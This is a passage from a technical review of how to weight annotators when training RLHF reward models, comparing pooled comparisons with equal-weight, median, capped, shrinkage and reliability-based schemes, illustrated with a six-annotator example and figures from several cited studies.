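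The other difficulty is that each voter may supply too little data. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested collecting a few dozen comparisons from each voter, but Moral Machine averages 14. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* found that models of individual respondents were too inaccurate with so few comparisons, so it used a model of each country as a voter, which gives countries equal votes regardless of population.

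WeBuildAI, a 2019 project on how a charity should distribute donated food, had far fewer people and more data on each. Wojtowicz and colleagues reuse its records, in which 19 people with a stake in the charity each answered 45 comparisons described by seven features, such as distance and poverty. They fitted a linear model to each person and tested it on choices left out of the fit. The models predicted 79.5% of these choices correctly for the food charity, and 87.8% in a study of kidney allocation with about 480 comparisons per person. For Community Alignment, with 57 comparisons per person, accuracy was 74.5%. For fairly active Moral Machine users, with 69 each, it was 60.1%, not much better than a coin flip. These last models were also so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have scored better on the usual measure of probabilistic error. Giving each such model one vote weights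 people equally, but the model may often vote differently from the person it represents.

#### Taking the median

Annotators can also gain by exaggerating when their weights are averaged. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators and two features, where the first annotator values only the first feature and the second values only the second. Response $a$ scores 1/2 on both features, while $b$ scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Averaging the annotators' honest weights favors $a$. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, the average favors $b$, which that annotator prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that even with more annotators, a single strategic one can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

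Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate, the best-fitting weights for one person):

1. Fit a linear reward function to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Draw a region of plausible weights around each fit. The region is wide for features on which that person's comparisons provide little evidence.
3. Pick one set of weights from each person's region and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
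4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favorable of these medians.

The median of the six annotators' fitted advantages is −2.20, and it stays there however consistently the prolific annotator chooses A. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, and they describe this assumption as easy to drop. With unequal numbers, each person would still contribute one estimate to the median, and only the widths of the regions would differ.

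The median also has faults. Suppose three annotators each care about a different one of three features, with weights $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Two of the three weights on each feature are zero, so the median is $(0,0,0)$. All three annotators would prefer a response that is better on every feature, but the median weights give every response the same score.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy for the average person as the numbers of annotators and comparisons per person both grow. The proof relies on the median being close to the average in a large group, which seems to require opinions to be distributed roughly symmetrically. Copying the six annotators a thousand times would leave the median at −2.20 and the average at −1.46. Their error bound also contains a term that grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubled, each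 person would have to supply four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant.

#### A random dictatorship in one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues combine individual models through an *equal-weight random dictatorship*, in which everyone has the same chance of being drawn. They show that a developer does not have to run the lottery. Let $v_z$ be the fraction of people whose fitted model prefers the first response on query $z$. A single set of weights $\theta$ gives every person the same average welfare as the lottery if it satisfies

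$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(v_z - \sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\Big] = 0.$$

This is the same equation that describes the best fit of the pooled likelihood, with $v_z$ in place of the frequency in the data. In effect, the developer fills in the missing ballots, so that everyone's model judges every query exactly once, and then trains in the ordinary way. (If people are unanimous on some queries, the solution may require infinitely large weights, which training can only approach.)

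Once models predict the missing votes, every person has an equal share on every query, and swapping two people's models doesn't change the result. Of these schemes, this one comes closest to anonymity when people answered different prompts. But the added votes are predictions, and they may not match what people want. The five poetry annotators' models would predict votes for gentle medical advice because those annotators like gentle feedback on poems, even if they would want a doctor to be blunt.

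The lottery also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed lottery there are groups of people for whom it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. This happens when one person or a small group feels strongly about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way.

For the six annotators, the methods give these results:

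| Method | Share of the blunt answer | Reward of blunt minus reward of gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled likelihood | 0.58 | +0.32 |
| Cap of 100 | 0.26 | −1.05 |
| Inverse-count weighting or balanced sampling | 0.23 | −1.19 |
| Average of individual models | 0.19 | −1.46 |
| Equal-weight random dictatorship | 0.17 | −1.61 |
| Median of individual models | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Every correction ranks the gentle answer first, but the margins differ by a factor of two, and reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this difference in the finished model's behavior. Giving each annotator one vote therefore does not determine a unique reward model.

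### Missing identifiers and multiple accounts

Without some record of who made which comparison, a developer cannot equalize people's total weights. The 580 wins and 420 losses in the example came from six people who made very unequal numbers of comparisons. The same results could have come from 100 people who made ten comparisons each, and then the equal-weight share would be 0.58 instead of 0.23. The comparisons would be identical in both cases, so a developer could not determine from them alone which case was true.

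Inverse-count weighting or a cap only requires storing the annotator's total next to each comparison, without a name. A company that sells preference data could supply that total without revealing anything else. An unusual total might still identify someone, such as the one annotator in Community Alignment with 249 conversations, but rounding would help. Fitting a separate model for each annotator requires more information, because the developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person. A conversation ID is a poor substitute for an annotator ID, because weighting conversations equally still gives more weight to annotators who have more of them.

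Multiple accounts are a more serious problem because equal weighting gives each one a vote. Under the pooled likelihood, the prolific annotator gains nothing by splitting 600 comparisons among six accounts. Under inverse-count weighting, those accounts hold six of eleven votes, and the blunt answer wins again as its share rises from 0.23 to 0.54. One comparison from each account would have the same effect on average, whereas under pooling the prolific annotator needed more than 400 comparisons to win. Inverse-count weighting thus protects against people who do a great deal of work but lacks the false-name-proofness that Conitzer and colleagues discuss.

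The weights $\min(1, b/m_i)$ are safer in this respect. A new account with one comparison has a total weight of one instead of a full vote of $b$, and no account's total weight can exceed the number of comparisons it supplied. Someone willing to do all the work can still escape the cap by using several accounts. Under a cap of 100, six accounts with 100 comparisons each would keep their full weight. A research platform that checks its participants' identities can probably prevent most duplicate accounts, but they are much harder to prevent when a chatbot collects ratings from anyone who signs up. Conversely, a family that shares one account has only a single vote between them.

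### Does equal weighting change the result in practice?

A brief search of the preprint literature found no study that trained reward models both with pooled comparisons and with equal weight per person. The nearest experiment is in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct either on a single aggregated label for each comparison or on every annotator's label separately. This choice changes how much a minority opinion on an item counts, but annotators who labeled more items have more influence in both versions.

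One published analysis weights annotators equally, though for a different purpose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers in preference datasets do not reflect real preferences. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases by likely cause and calculated the average size of the score change in two ways. The pair-level average counts each case once. The annotator-weighted average averages each person's cases first, then averages those results across people, so people with more cases do not count more.

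| Likely cause of the change | Pair-level average | Annotator-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Careless or confused rating | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All 44 cases | 34.96 | 33.17 |

The two averages differ by less than one point within each category, so Ghafouri and colleagues report only the pair-level figures in their main results. Over all cases, the gap is 1.8 points. Equal weighting presumably also changed the mix of categories, which would not show up in a comparison within categories.

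These figures have little bearing on reward models. They measure how far people's ratings moved, regardless of direction, rather than which responses people liked, and the sample includes only changes of 15 points or more. The two averages could match exactly even if the busy annotators wanted blunt answers and the rest wanted gentle ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether weighting annotators by their consistency would improve a reward model.

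Wojtowicz and colleagues come closer to the question. They fitted preferences for 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and calculated how each person would fare under pooled RLHF, the equal-weight random dictatorship and the utilitarian optimum, which maximizes total welfare. When they assumed that people choose almost without error, each of the three left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would. Welfare varied least from person to person under the random dictatorship, much more under pooled RLHF and most under the utilitarian optimum.

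The random dictatorship lost 26.0% of the best possible total welfare. On the other datasets, it lost 15.7% for kidney allocation, 31.0% for the food charity and 41.8% for Moral Machine. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. Wojtowicz and colleagues give no matching figure for pooled RLHF, so these percentages do not show whether equal weighting raised or lowered total welfare.

It is also unclear whether this was a comparison of equal with unequal weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not say whether the RLHF baseline weighted annotators in proportion to the comparisons they had made. If it did not, it may already have given everyone the same weight. The difference in how evenly welfare was spread does not show that the weights were unequal. The paper's theory does imply that pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship nearly coincide when people choose decisively and have equal shares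 on every query. But the same pattern is reported for all four datasets, including the food charity, where unequal counts cannot explain it because everybody answered 45 comparisons.

Community Alignment may be a poor place to look for a large effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues left out everyone with fewer than 20 responses, and about a third of the original 3,603 annotators are missing from their analysis. Those people would have gained the most from equal weighting. The dataset's comparisons are also spread more evenly across annotators than in most datasets. The earlier formula gives the gap between the pooled and equal-weight shares for a weak correlation of 0.1 between activity and opinion and a standard deviation of 0.3 in people's win shares. The gap is 1.5 percentage points if the standard deviation of people's counts is half their average, and 9 points if the effective number of annotators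 is a tenth of the headcount. A developer who trained a reward model both ways could therefore find almost no difference on fairly even data and still see a substantial one on data from a few prolific workers.

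## What equal weighting costs in precision, and compromises between people and comparisons

Inverse-count weighting gives someone who answered once the same total weight as someone who answered 600 times. But one comparison is poor evidence about a person. Someone who prefers blunt answers 60% of the time will seem, from a single comparison, to want them either always or never. Equal weighting can therefore make the fitted reward noisier.

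### Kish's effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a standard way to measure this cost. Suppose comparison $m$ has weight $w_m$, and the answers vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted win share then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_m w_m^2 / (\sum_m w_m)^2$. An unweighted average of $N$ comparisons has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the number of unweighted comparisons that would be just as precise:

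$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m w_m\right)^2}{\sum_m w_m^2}.$$

This is Kish's effective sample size, after Leslie Kish, who set out the idea in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. It has the same form as the effective number of annotators, but it counts comparisons instead of people. Under inverse-count weighting each person's weights sum to one, so the formula becomes

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/m_i}.$$

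For the six annotators, this is $36/(1/600 + 5/80)$, or about 561, so their 1,000 comparisons give only as much precision as 561 would with uniform weights. The sampling variance rises by a factor of about 1.8. Each of the six picks their favored answer 90% of the time, so the answer variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The standard error of the blunt answer's share rises from 0.95 to 1.27 percentage points, which is a small increase compared with the correction of 35 points.

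The loss of precision depends mainly on the people with few comparisons. If the prolific annotator made 1,200 comparisons instead of 600, the effective sample size would rise only from 561 to 568. If 94 people who made one comparison each joined the original six, the 1,094 comparisons would have an effective sample size of only 106, and the variance would be ten times what it is under pooling.

### Why pooling can be less precise

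The calculation so far assumes that only the annotators matter. A developer usually wants a model that suits a larger population, from which the annotators are a sample. The result then also varies with who happened to take part, and pooling increases this variation because it relies on fewer people.

Let $\tau^2$ be the *between-person variance*, the variance of people's true win shares across the population, and let $\sigma^2$ now stand for the noise in each person's answers around their own win share. If counts are unrelated to preferences, the weighted share varies around the population average with variance

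$$\frac{\tau^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of annotators, calculated from each person's share of the total weight. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived a survey version of this result, in which people from the same neighborhood give correlated answers. Here the correlated answers come from the same person.

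The six annotators' own win shares suggest a between-person variance of about 0.1. Pooling gives an effective sample of 2.55 annotators and 1,000 comparisons, so its variance is $0.1/2.55 + 0.09/1000$, or 0.039. Equal weighting gives an effective sample of 6 annotators and 561 comparisons, for a variance of 0.017. Equal weighting therefore more than halves the variance, even though it loses the equivalent of 439 comparisons.

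#### The variance-minimizing weights

Annotator $i$'s observed win share differs from the population average because people differ and because answers are noisy, so its variance is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m_i$. At the best set of weights, moving a little weight from one person to another must leave the total variance unchanged. This happens when each person's weight, multiplied by their variance, is the same for everyone:

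$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m_i}.$$

Researchers who combine the results of several medical studies use the same rule, with studies in place of people. For the six annotators, with $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, it gives these shares of the total weight:

| Between-person variance $\tau^2$ | Prolific annotator | Each other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 27% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 16.6% |

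If $\tau^2 = 0$, everybody has the same preferences and the weights are exactly proportional to the number of comparisons each person supplies, as in the pooled likelihood. If $\tau^2 = 0.1$, we learn almost nothing about anyone else from a thousand more answers by one person, and the weights are almost equal. In the middle case, people's win shares typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points, and the prolific annotator should get a little less than twice the weight of each of the others, rather than 7.5 times.

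A person's weight levels off as they supply more comparisons. It reaches half its maximum at $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ comparisons, which is 90 in the middle case. When $\tau^2 = 0.1$, that number is less than one, so a person with one comparison gets 53% of the maximum weight and a person with ten gets 92%.

Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, studied the same problem for yes-or-no data, such as whether a phone user accepts a suggested word. They describe the best achievable variance as roughly the variance from averaging at most $1/\tau^2$ answers per person. The optimal weights therefore act much like a cap on the number of answers per person, and the cap is lower when people disagree more.

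Exact equality costs little when disagreement is large. Every person's variance lies between $\tau^2$ and $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, which implies that

$$\frac{\text{variance with equal weights}}{\text{smallest possible variance}} \;\leq\; \frac{(2\tau^2 + \sigma^2)^2}{4\tau^2(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)}.$$

With $\tau^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, the limit is 1.11, so equal weighting can never raise the variance by more than 11%, however uneven the counts are. With $\tau^2 = 0.001$, the limit is 23, so the variance could be up to 23 times as large. Equal weighting loses much precision mainly when people nearly agree, which is also when there is little bias for it to correct.

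A developer has to estimate $\tau^2$, usually by taking the variance of the annotators' observed win shares and subtracting the part that answer noise would produce. This works well with hundreds of annotators, but with six, the estimate depends almost entirely on the one person who likes blunt answers.

### When prolific annotators think differently

The variance-minimizing weights are best only if the number of comparisons a person makes is unrelated to what they prefer. Cummings and colleagues call this assumption crucial and expect it to fail in some settings, such as when people with wordier writing styles supply more text.

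Suppose 90 occasional annotators make 10 comparisons each and choose the blunt answer 46% of the time on average, while 10 prolific ones make 500 each and choose it 62% of the time. The average person chooses it 47.6% of the time. Let $\tau^2$ be 0.01 within each group and $\sigma^2$ be 0.24. The formula then gives each prolific annotator 3.2 times the weight of an occasional one. The estimated share is 50.2%, so the blunt answer gets the higher reward. Compared with equal weighting, these weights reduce the standard error from 1.78 to 1.67 percentage points but introduce a bias of 2.6 points. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would shrink the standard error but not the bias. Pooling all the comparisons is much worse, with an estimated share of 59.6%.

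Biostatisticians study this problem as *informative cluster size*. A cluster is a group of related measurements, such as those of one patient's teeth, and its size is informative when it is related to the outcome. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of dental patients. Patients with fewer remaining teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition, so averaging over teeth makes the typical patient look healthier than averaging over patients does.

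Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001) proposed drawing one measurement at random from each cluster and analyzing the measurements drawn, then repeating this many times and averaging the results. Williamson and co-authors (2003) showed that weighting each measurement by one over the size of its cluster gives the same answer in large samples with much less computation. Their method is inverse-count weighting, with patients as the clusters instead of annotators.

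Prolific annotators can differ from others without biasing the average. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* describes two definitions of informative cluster size. Some statisticians call cluster size informative whenever it is related to the hidden characteristics of the cluster, while Hoffman and her co-authors required it to affect the expected outcome. If busy annotators held stronger opinions than the rest but were evenly split between preferring blunt and gentle answers, only the first definition would apply, and the pooled share would be right on average. The most active Community Notes raters were further apart than other raters and also shifted toward one side, and only the shift would bias an average.

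Analysts often fit *mixed models*, which give each cluster its own random deviation from a common average, but these more elaborate models do not necessarily solve the problem. Seaman and colleagues explain that if clusters differ only in their overall level, and that level is related to cluster size, mixed models still estimate the other effects correctly but give a biased estimate of the average level. For a reward model, the corresponding risk is bias in estimating the preferences that vary from person to person, which are the ones equal weighting is meant to protect.

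The number of comparisons annotators supply can also be related to what they judge. If prolific annotators handle most of the medical prompts, a difference between medical and other prompts may be a difference between annotators. Seaman and colleagues discuss a remedy by Huang and Leroux that gives each cluster equal weight within every category, much like normalizing annotators' votes within topics. It works only if every cluster contains every category. A second version fills the gaps by assuming larger, unobserved clusters, but Seaman and colleagues doubt that results about these are of scientific interest. The same doubt applies to filling in annotators' missing votes with predictions.

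#### Choosing the target first

Medical trials that assign whole hospitals to a treatment face the same choice between two averages. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for these trials, distinguishes an effect that weights patients equally from one that weights hospitals equally, and treats the choice as part of defining what the trial measures. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues likewise consider the central statistical challenge when annotators differ to be deciding what to estimate, more than fitting a richer model.

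*Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* calculated both averages for TRIGGER, a trial of blood-transfusion policies. On some outcomes they differed by more than 10%, and in every such case the effect was smaller when hospitals had equal weight. Chance would probably have produced differences in both directions. The paper found no formal test for informative cluster size and recommends comparing the two estimates directly. A developer with annotator records could do the same by fitting one reward model to the pooled comparisons and another with annotators weighted equally. A large difference between the two models would be a reason to distrust any weights that depend on counts.

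### Partial pooling

Sometimes a developer wants to know what each annotator prefers as well as what the average is. *Partial pooling* estimates each person's preferences as a blend of their own data and the group average:

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_i\,\hat\theta_i + (1 - \omega_i)\,\hat\theta_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the estimate from person $i$'s data alone, $V_i$ is its sampling variance, and $\hat\theta_{\text{pop}}$ is the group average. For a win share, $V_i = \sigma^2/m_i$, so partial pooling gives more weight to a person's own estimate when they have made more comparisons. With $\tau^2 = 0.1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ and a group average of 0.23, it reduces the observed win share of someone who made one comparison and chose the blunt answer from 1 to about 0.64, but hardly changes the prolific annotator's share of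 0.9.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to PRISM, whose participants scored responses from 0 to 100. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trained one reward model on pooled PRISM comparisons, then fitted a straight line for each participant that converts the model's reward into that person's score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_i \times \text{reward} + \beta_i + \text{noise}.$$

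The slope $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly a person's scores respond to reward, and the offset $\beta_i$ is their baseline, since some people give everything high marks. PEBS shrinks both toward the group averages. Raj tested it on 1,394 raters with between 6 and 144 scores each:

| Method | Typical error on held-out scores (points) | Reduction from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | 0 |
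| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the 8.58% gain came from fitting people separately, and shrinking the offsets alone achieved 7.46%. So the main benefit was learning who gives high or low marks in general. The gain fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, a stricter test. Shrinkage mattered more for people with little data. It beat the common line from five ratings per person onward, whereas separate lines needed about 20 to break even. But at around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the common line.

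The accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person preferred was 68.34% with both the common line and PEBS, because a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. PEBS improves predictions of how many points an individual will give, but it does not change the underlying reward model, which has already learned from pooled comparisons, or how much each person counts in it.

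For the group average in PEBS, Raj weights each person's slope by $1/V_i$, which is the variance-minimizing formula with $\tau^2$ set to zero. If everyone had scored equally varied responses, a rater with 144 scores would have 24 times the weight of one with 6. By Raj's estimates, the sampling variance for the raters with the fewest scores is about four times the between-person variance, so including $\tau^2$ would reduce the ratio from 24 to about 4.

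Shrinking every annotator's estimate toward the variance-minimizing average, $\hat\theta_{\text{pop}}$, and then giving each annotator one vote does not restore equal weighting. The average of the shrunken estimates is exactly $\hat\theta_{\text{pop}}$, because the deviations $\omega_i(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_{\text{pop}})$ add up to zero. The weights still depend on comparison counts, since the shrunken estimate for a person with little data mostly reflects the group average. Partial pooling can also make predictions worse for individuals, as PEBS did for 28.1% of raters. Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities, who may be overrepresented among people with few ratings.

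### Choosing a cap

Capping each person's contribution is a simpler compromise, because it requires no estimate of $\tau^2$. Most research on how to choose the cap comes from *differential privacy*, a set of methods that add random noise to a result so that nobody can infer whether a particular person's data was used. The more data one person may contribute, the more noise these methods must add.

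Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, begin with a private estimate of a total. Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s contribution, $T$ the cap and $\varepsilon$ the privacy parameter, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The expected error is at most

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_i \max(0,\, x_i - T).$$

The first term is the privacy noise, and the second is the bias from cutting off large contributions. Raising the cap by one unit adds $1/\varepsilon$ to the noise and removes one unit of bias for each person still above it, so the best cap leaves about $1/\varepsilon$ people above it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best cap limits about the ten largest contributors, no matter how much they contributed. Amin and colleagues compared this cap with the median, a common rule of thumb, when estimating the number of ratings in MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million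 film ratings. The median did much worse for most values of $\varepsilon$.

They found a similar "sweet spot" for training models. The bias there disappears if all users are alike, but they warn that very active users often behave differently from occasional ones.

Their results do not transfer directly to reward models, because they measure bias against the pooled data. By that measure, a cap underrepresents prolific people. For a developer who wants to represent the average person, the pooled data are already biased and a cap reduces the bias, although the trade-off with variance remains. The table shows the effect of limiting each person's total weight while keeping all the data, using the 90 occasional and 10 prolific annotators from the earlier example. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance, in percentage points.

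| Cap on total weight | Standard error | Total error if prolific people favor blunt answers by 2 points more | Total error if they favor them by 16 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (equal weights) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| None (pooling) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 12.3 |

If the two groups differ by only 2 points, a cap of about 30 is slightly better than equal weighting. If they differ by 16, as in the original example, the best cap is close to 10. Too low a cap adds a tenth of a point of error here, while too high a cap can add ten points. The asymmetry would be weaker if people disagreed less, because answer noise would then make up more of the error.

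The table assumes that the developer reduces the weight of prolific people's comparisons instead of discarding some of them. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy*, compared the two approaches for private averages, assuming that everyone's data come from the same distribution. They proved that the best discarding rule gives at most four times the variance of the best weights, and found cases where the ratio approaches 1.5. The best weights take the form $\min(1, b/m_i)$, the same as the soft cap for preference data.

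Caps in differential privacy depend on records of who contributed what, just as caps on preference data do. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that an organization may therefore have to keep identifiers it could otherwise have deleted, just to apply a method meant to protect privacy.

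## Weighting annotators by reliability or by the population they represent

Caps and inverse-count weights limit how far one person's influence can exceed another's. Some developers want unequal influence, either because they think certain annotators judge better or because the annotators do not resemble the people who will use the model. In both cases the weights should depend on something other than how many comparisons each person supplied.

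### The best weights when there is a right answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and judge $i$ picks the right one with probability $p_i$. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups of this kind, whose members have identical objectives but different abilities. The rule that is right most often is a weighted majority vote in which judge $i$ has the weight

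$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This result assumes that judges make their errors independently and that each answer is equally likely to be right before anyone votes (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*). The best guess is then the answer that makes the observed votes more probable. Each vote for an answer multiplies that answer's odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights.

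Three judges with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first says A and the others say B, those votes have probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if A is right and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if B is right, so the odds favor A by four to one. The first judge always outweighs the other two together, and following that judge alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two judges then outweigh the third, so the best rule is a simple majority, which is right 83% of the time.

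A judge who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A judge who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The formula does not depend on how many other questions a judge has answered. That number matters only when someone has to estimate the accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich note that a judge who got every test question right would receive an infinite weight, and for very short records they use the estimated accuracy minus one half instead. One can also start from a prior belief about accuracy. If all accuracies are equally likely beforehand, three right answers out of three count as an accuracy of 80%, for a weight of 1.4, while 570 out of 600 gives a weight of 2.9. People with short records therefore still get less weight, but in this example the weights differ by a factor of two, while the numbers of answers differ by a factor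 of 200.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Preference data has no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met the same difficulty with medical records, where several observers may describe a patient and nobody knows the true description. Their solution estimates the truth and the observers' error rates together. In its simplest form it works like this:

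1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy from how often they agree with the guesses.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving each person the weight $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$ for their estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full model gives each person a separate error rate for each true answer, since a doctor may often miss an illness but rarely report one that isn't there.

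This needs several people per question. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the idea to comparisons, in a model known as Crowd-BT. Each item has a Bradley–Terry score, and annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability of reporting the underlying preference instead of its reverse:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } A) = \eta_k\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big).$$

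Because an item's score affects all its comparisons, the model can judge an annotator's answer even on a pair that nobody else compared.

### Reliability weights for language models

RE-PO, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RE-PO*, puts a language model in place of the item scores. For each comparison, it calculates a confidence $\gamma$ that the label is correct:

$$\gamma = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)},$$

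where $p$ is the probability that the current model gives to the annotator's choice. The annotator's reliability is the average confidence in their labels. Training then gives the reported choice a weight of $\gamma$ and the opposite choice a weight of $1-\gamma$. A label with a confidence of 0.2 therefore pushes the model mostly in the direction its annotator rejected.

Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators in which four people judged each pair. They trained two small open models with ordinary DPO and with the RE-PO version, then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the responses with reference answers.

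| Model | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, RE-PO | Raw win rate, DPO | Raw win rate, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 26.4% | 28.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.0 points was measured on other datasets, which did not identify annotators. Cao and colleagues treated the labels in those datasets as the work of one virtual annotator, so the gain cannot come from weighting people differently.

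RE-PO does not correct for unequal counts. The weights $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ sum to one for every comparison, so someone who supplies ten times as many comparisons still has ten times the total weight in training. A developer could multiply each term by $1/m_i$ as well, but the MultiPref experiment did not include this correction.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) return to the Dawid–Skene procedure in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, RGPO, first infers one label per comparison (first response, second response or tie) along with each annotator's reliability. It then drops the inferred ties and gives the remaining comparisons more weight when reliable annotators agree on them. With Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, RGPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 35.8%, so the estimates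 account for most of the gain. Some other scores fell slightly. For example, DPO's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The MultiPref annotators with the lowest reliability scores, below 0.4, were mainly people who had labeled very few comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of data, so people who did little work can lose influence without having judged badly. RGPO also classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple aggregation, and left them out of training. Annotators presumably disagreed on many of these. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no annotator identifiers. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, so those results provide little evidence about weighting actual people.

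### How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

RE-PO and RGPO both assume that each comparison has one underlying preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. *Diverging Preferences* examined why annotators disagree in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators had clearly opposed preferences on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. In a sample of these cases, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

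Suppose the six annotators each judge the same set of medical questions once. One chooses the blunt answer 90% of the time, and the other five choose the gentle answer 90% of the time. The Dawid–Skene procedure starts from the majority vote, which nearly always favors the gentle answer, and estimates that the lone annotator is right about 10% of the time. That person's weight becomes $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or −2.20, so each of their votes for a blunt answer counts as evidence for a gentle one. This is worse for the annotator than having no vote, even though they are as consistent as the other five.

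Unequal counts can reverse the result. When the lone annotator supplies the original 600 comparisons and the others supply 80 each, spread over different questions, blunt answers win 58% of the time. Suppose RE-PO's update rules are applied to a model that learns only the value of bluntness. The model starts with no preference between the answers, and every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9, the starting value that worked best for Cao and colleagues. The pooled majority pulls the model slightly toward blunt answers, which makes the prolific annotator look more reliable and the others less reliable. This pulls the model further toward blunt answers, until it prefers them with a probability of about 0.91.

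| | Annotator who prefers blunt answers | Each annotator who prefers gentle answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often they choose their preferred answer | 90% | 90% |
| Inferred reliability, one vote each per question | about 10% | about 90% |
| Inferred reliability, 600 comparisons against 80 each | above 95% | below 5% |

The reward advantage of the blunt answer rises from 0.32 under ordinary pooling to more than 2.2, because the procedure treats five of the six people as almost always wrong and reverses their labels. Swapping the sides, and everyone's reliability with them, fits the choices equally well, so the procedure's starting point determines which side it treats as reliable.

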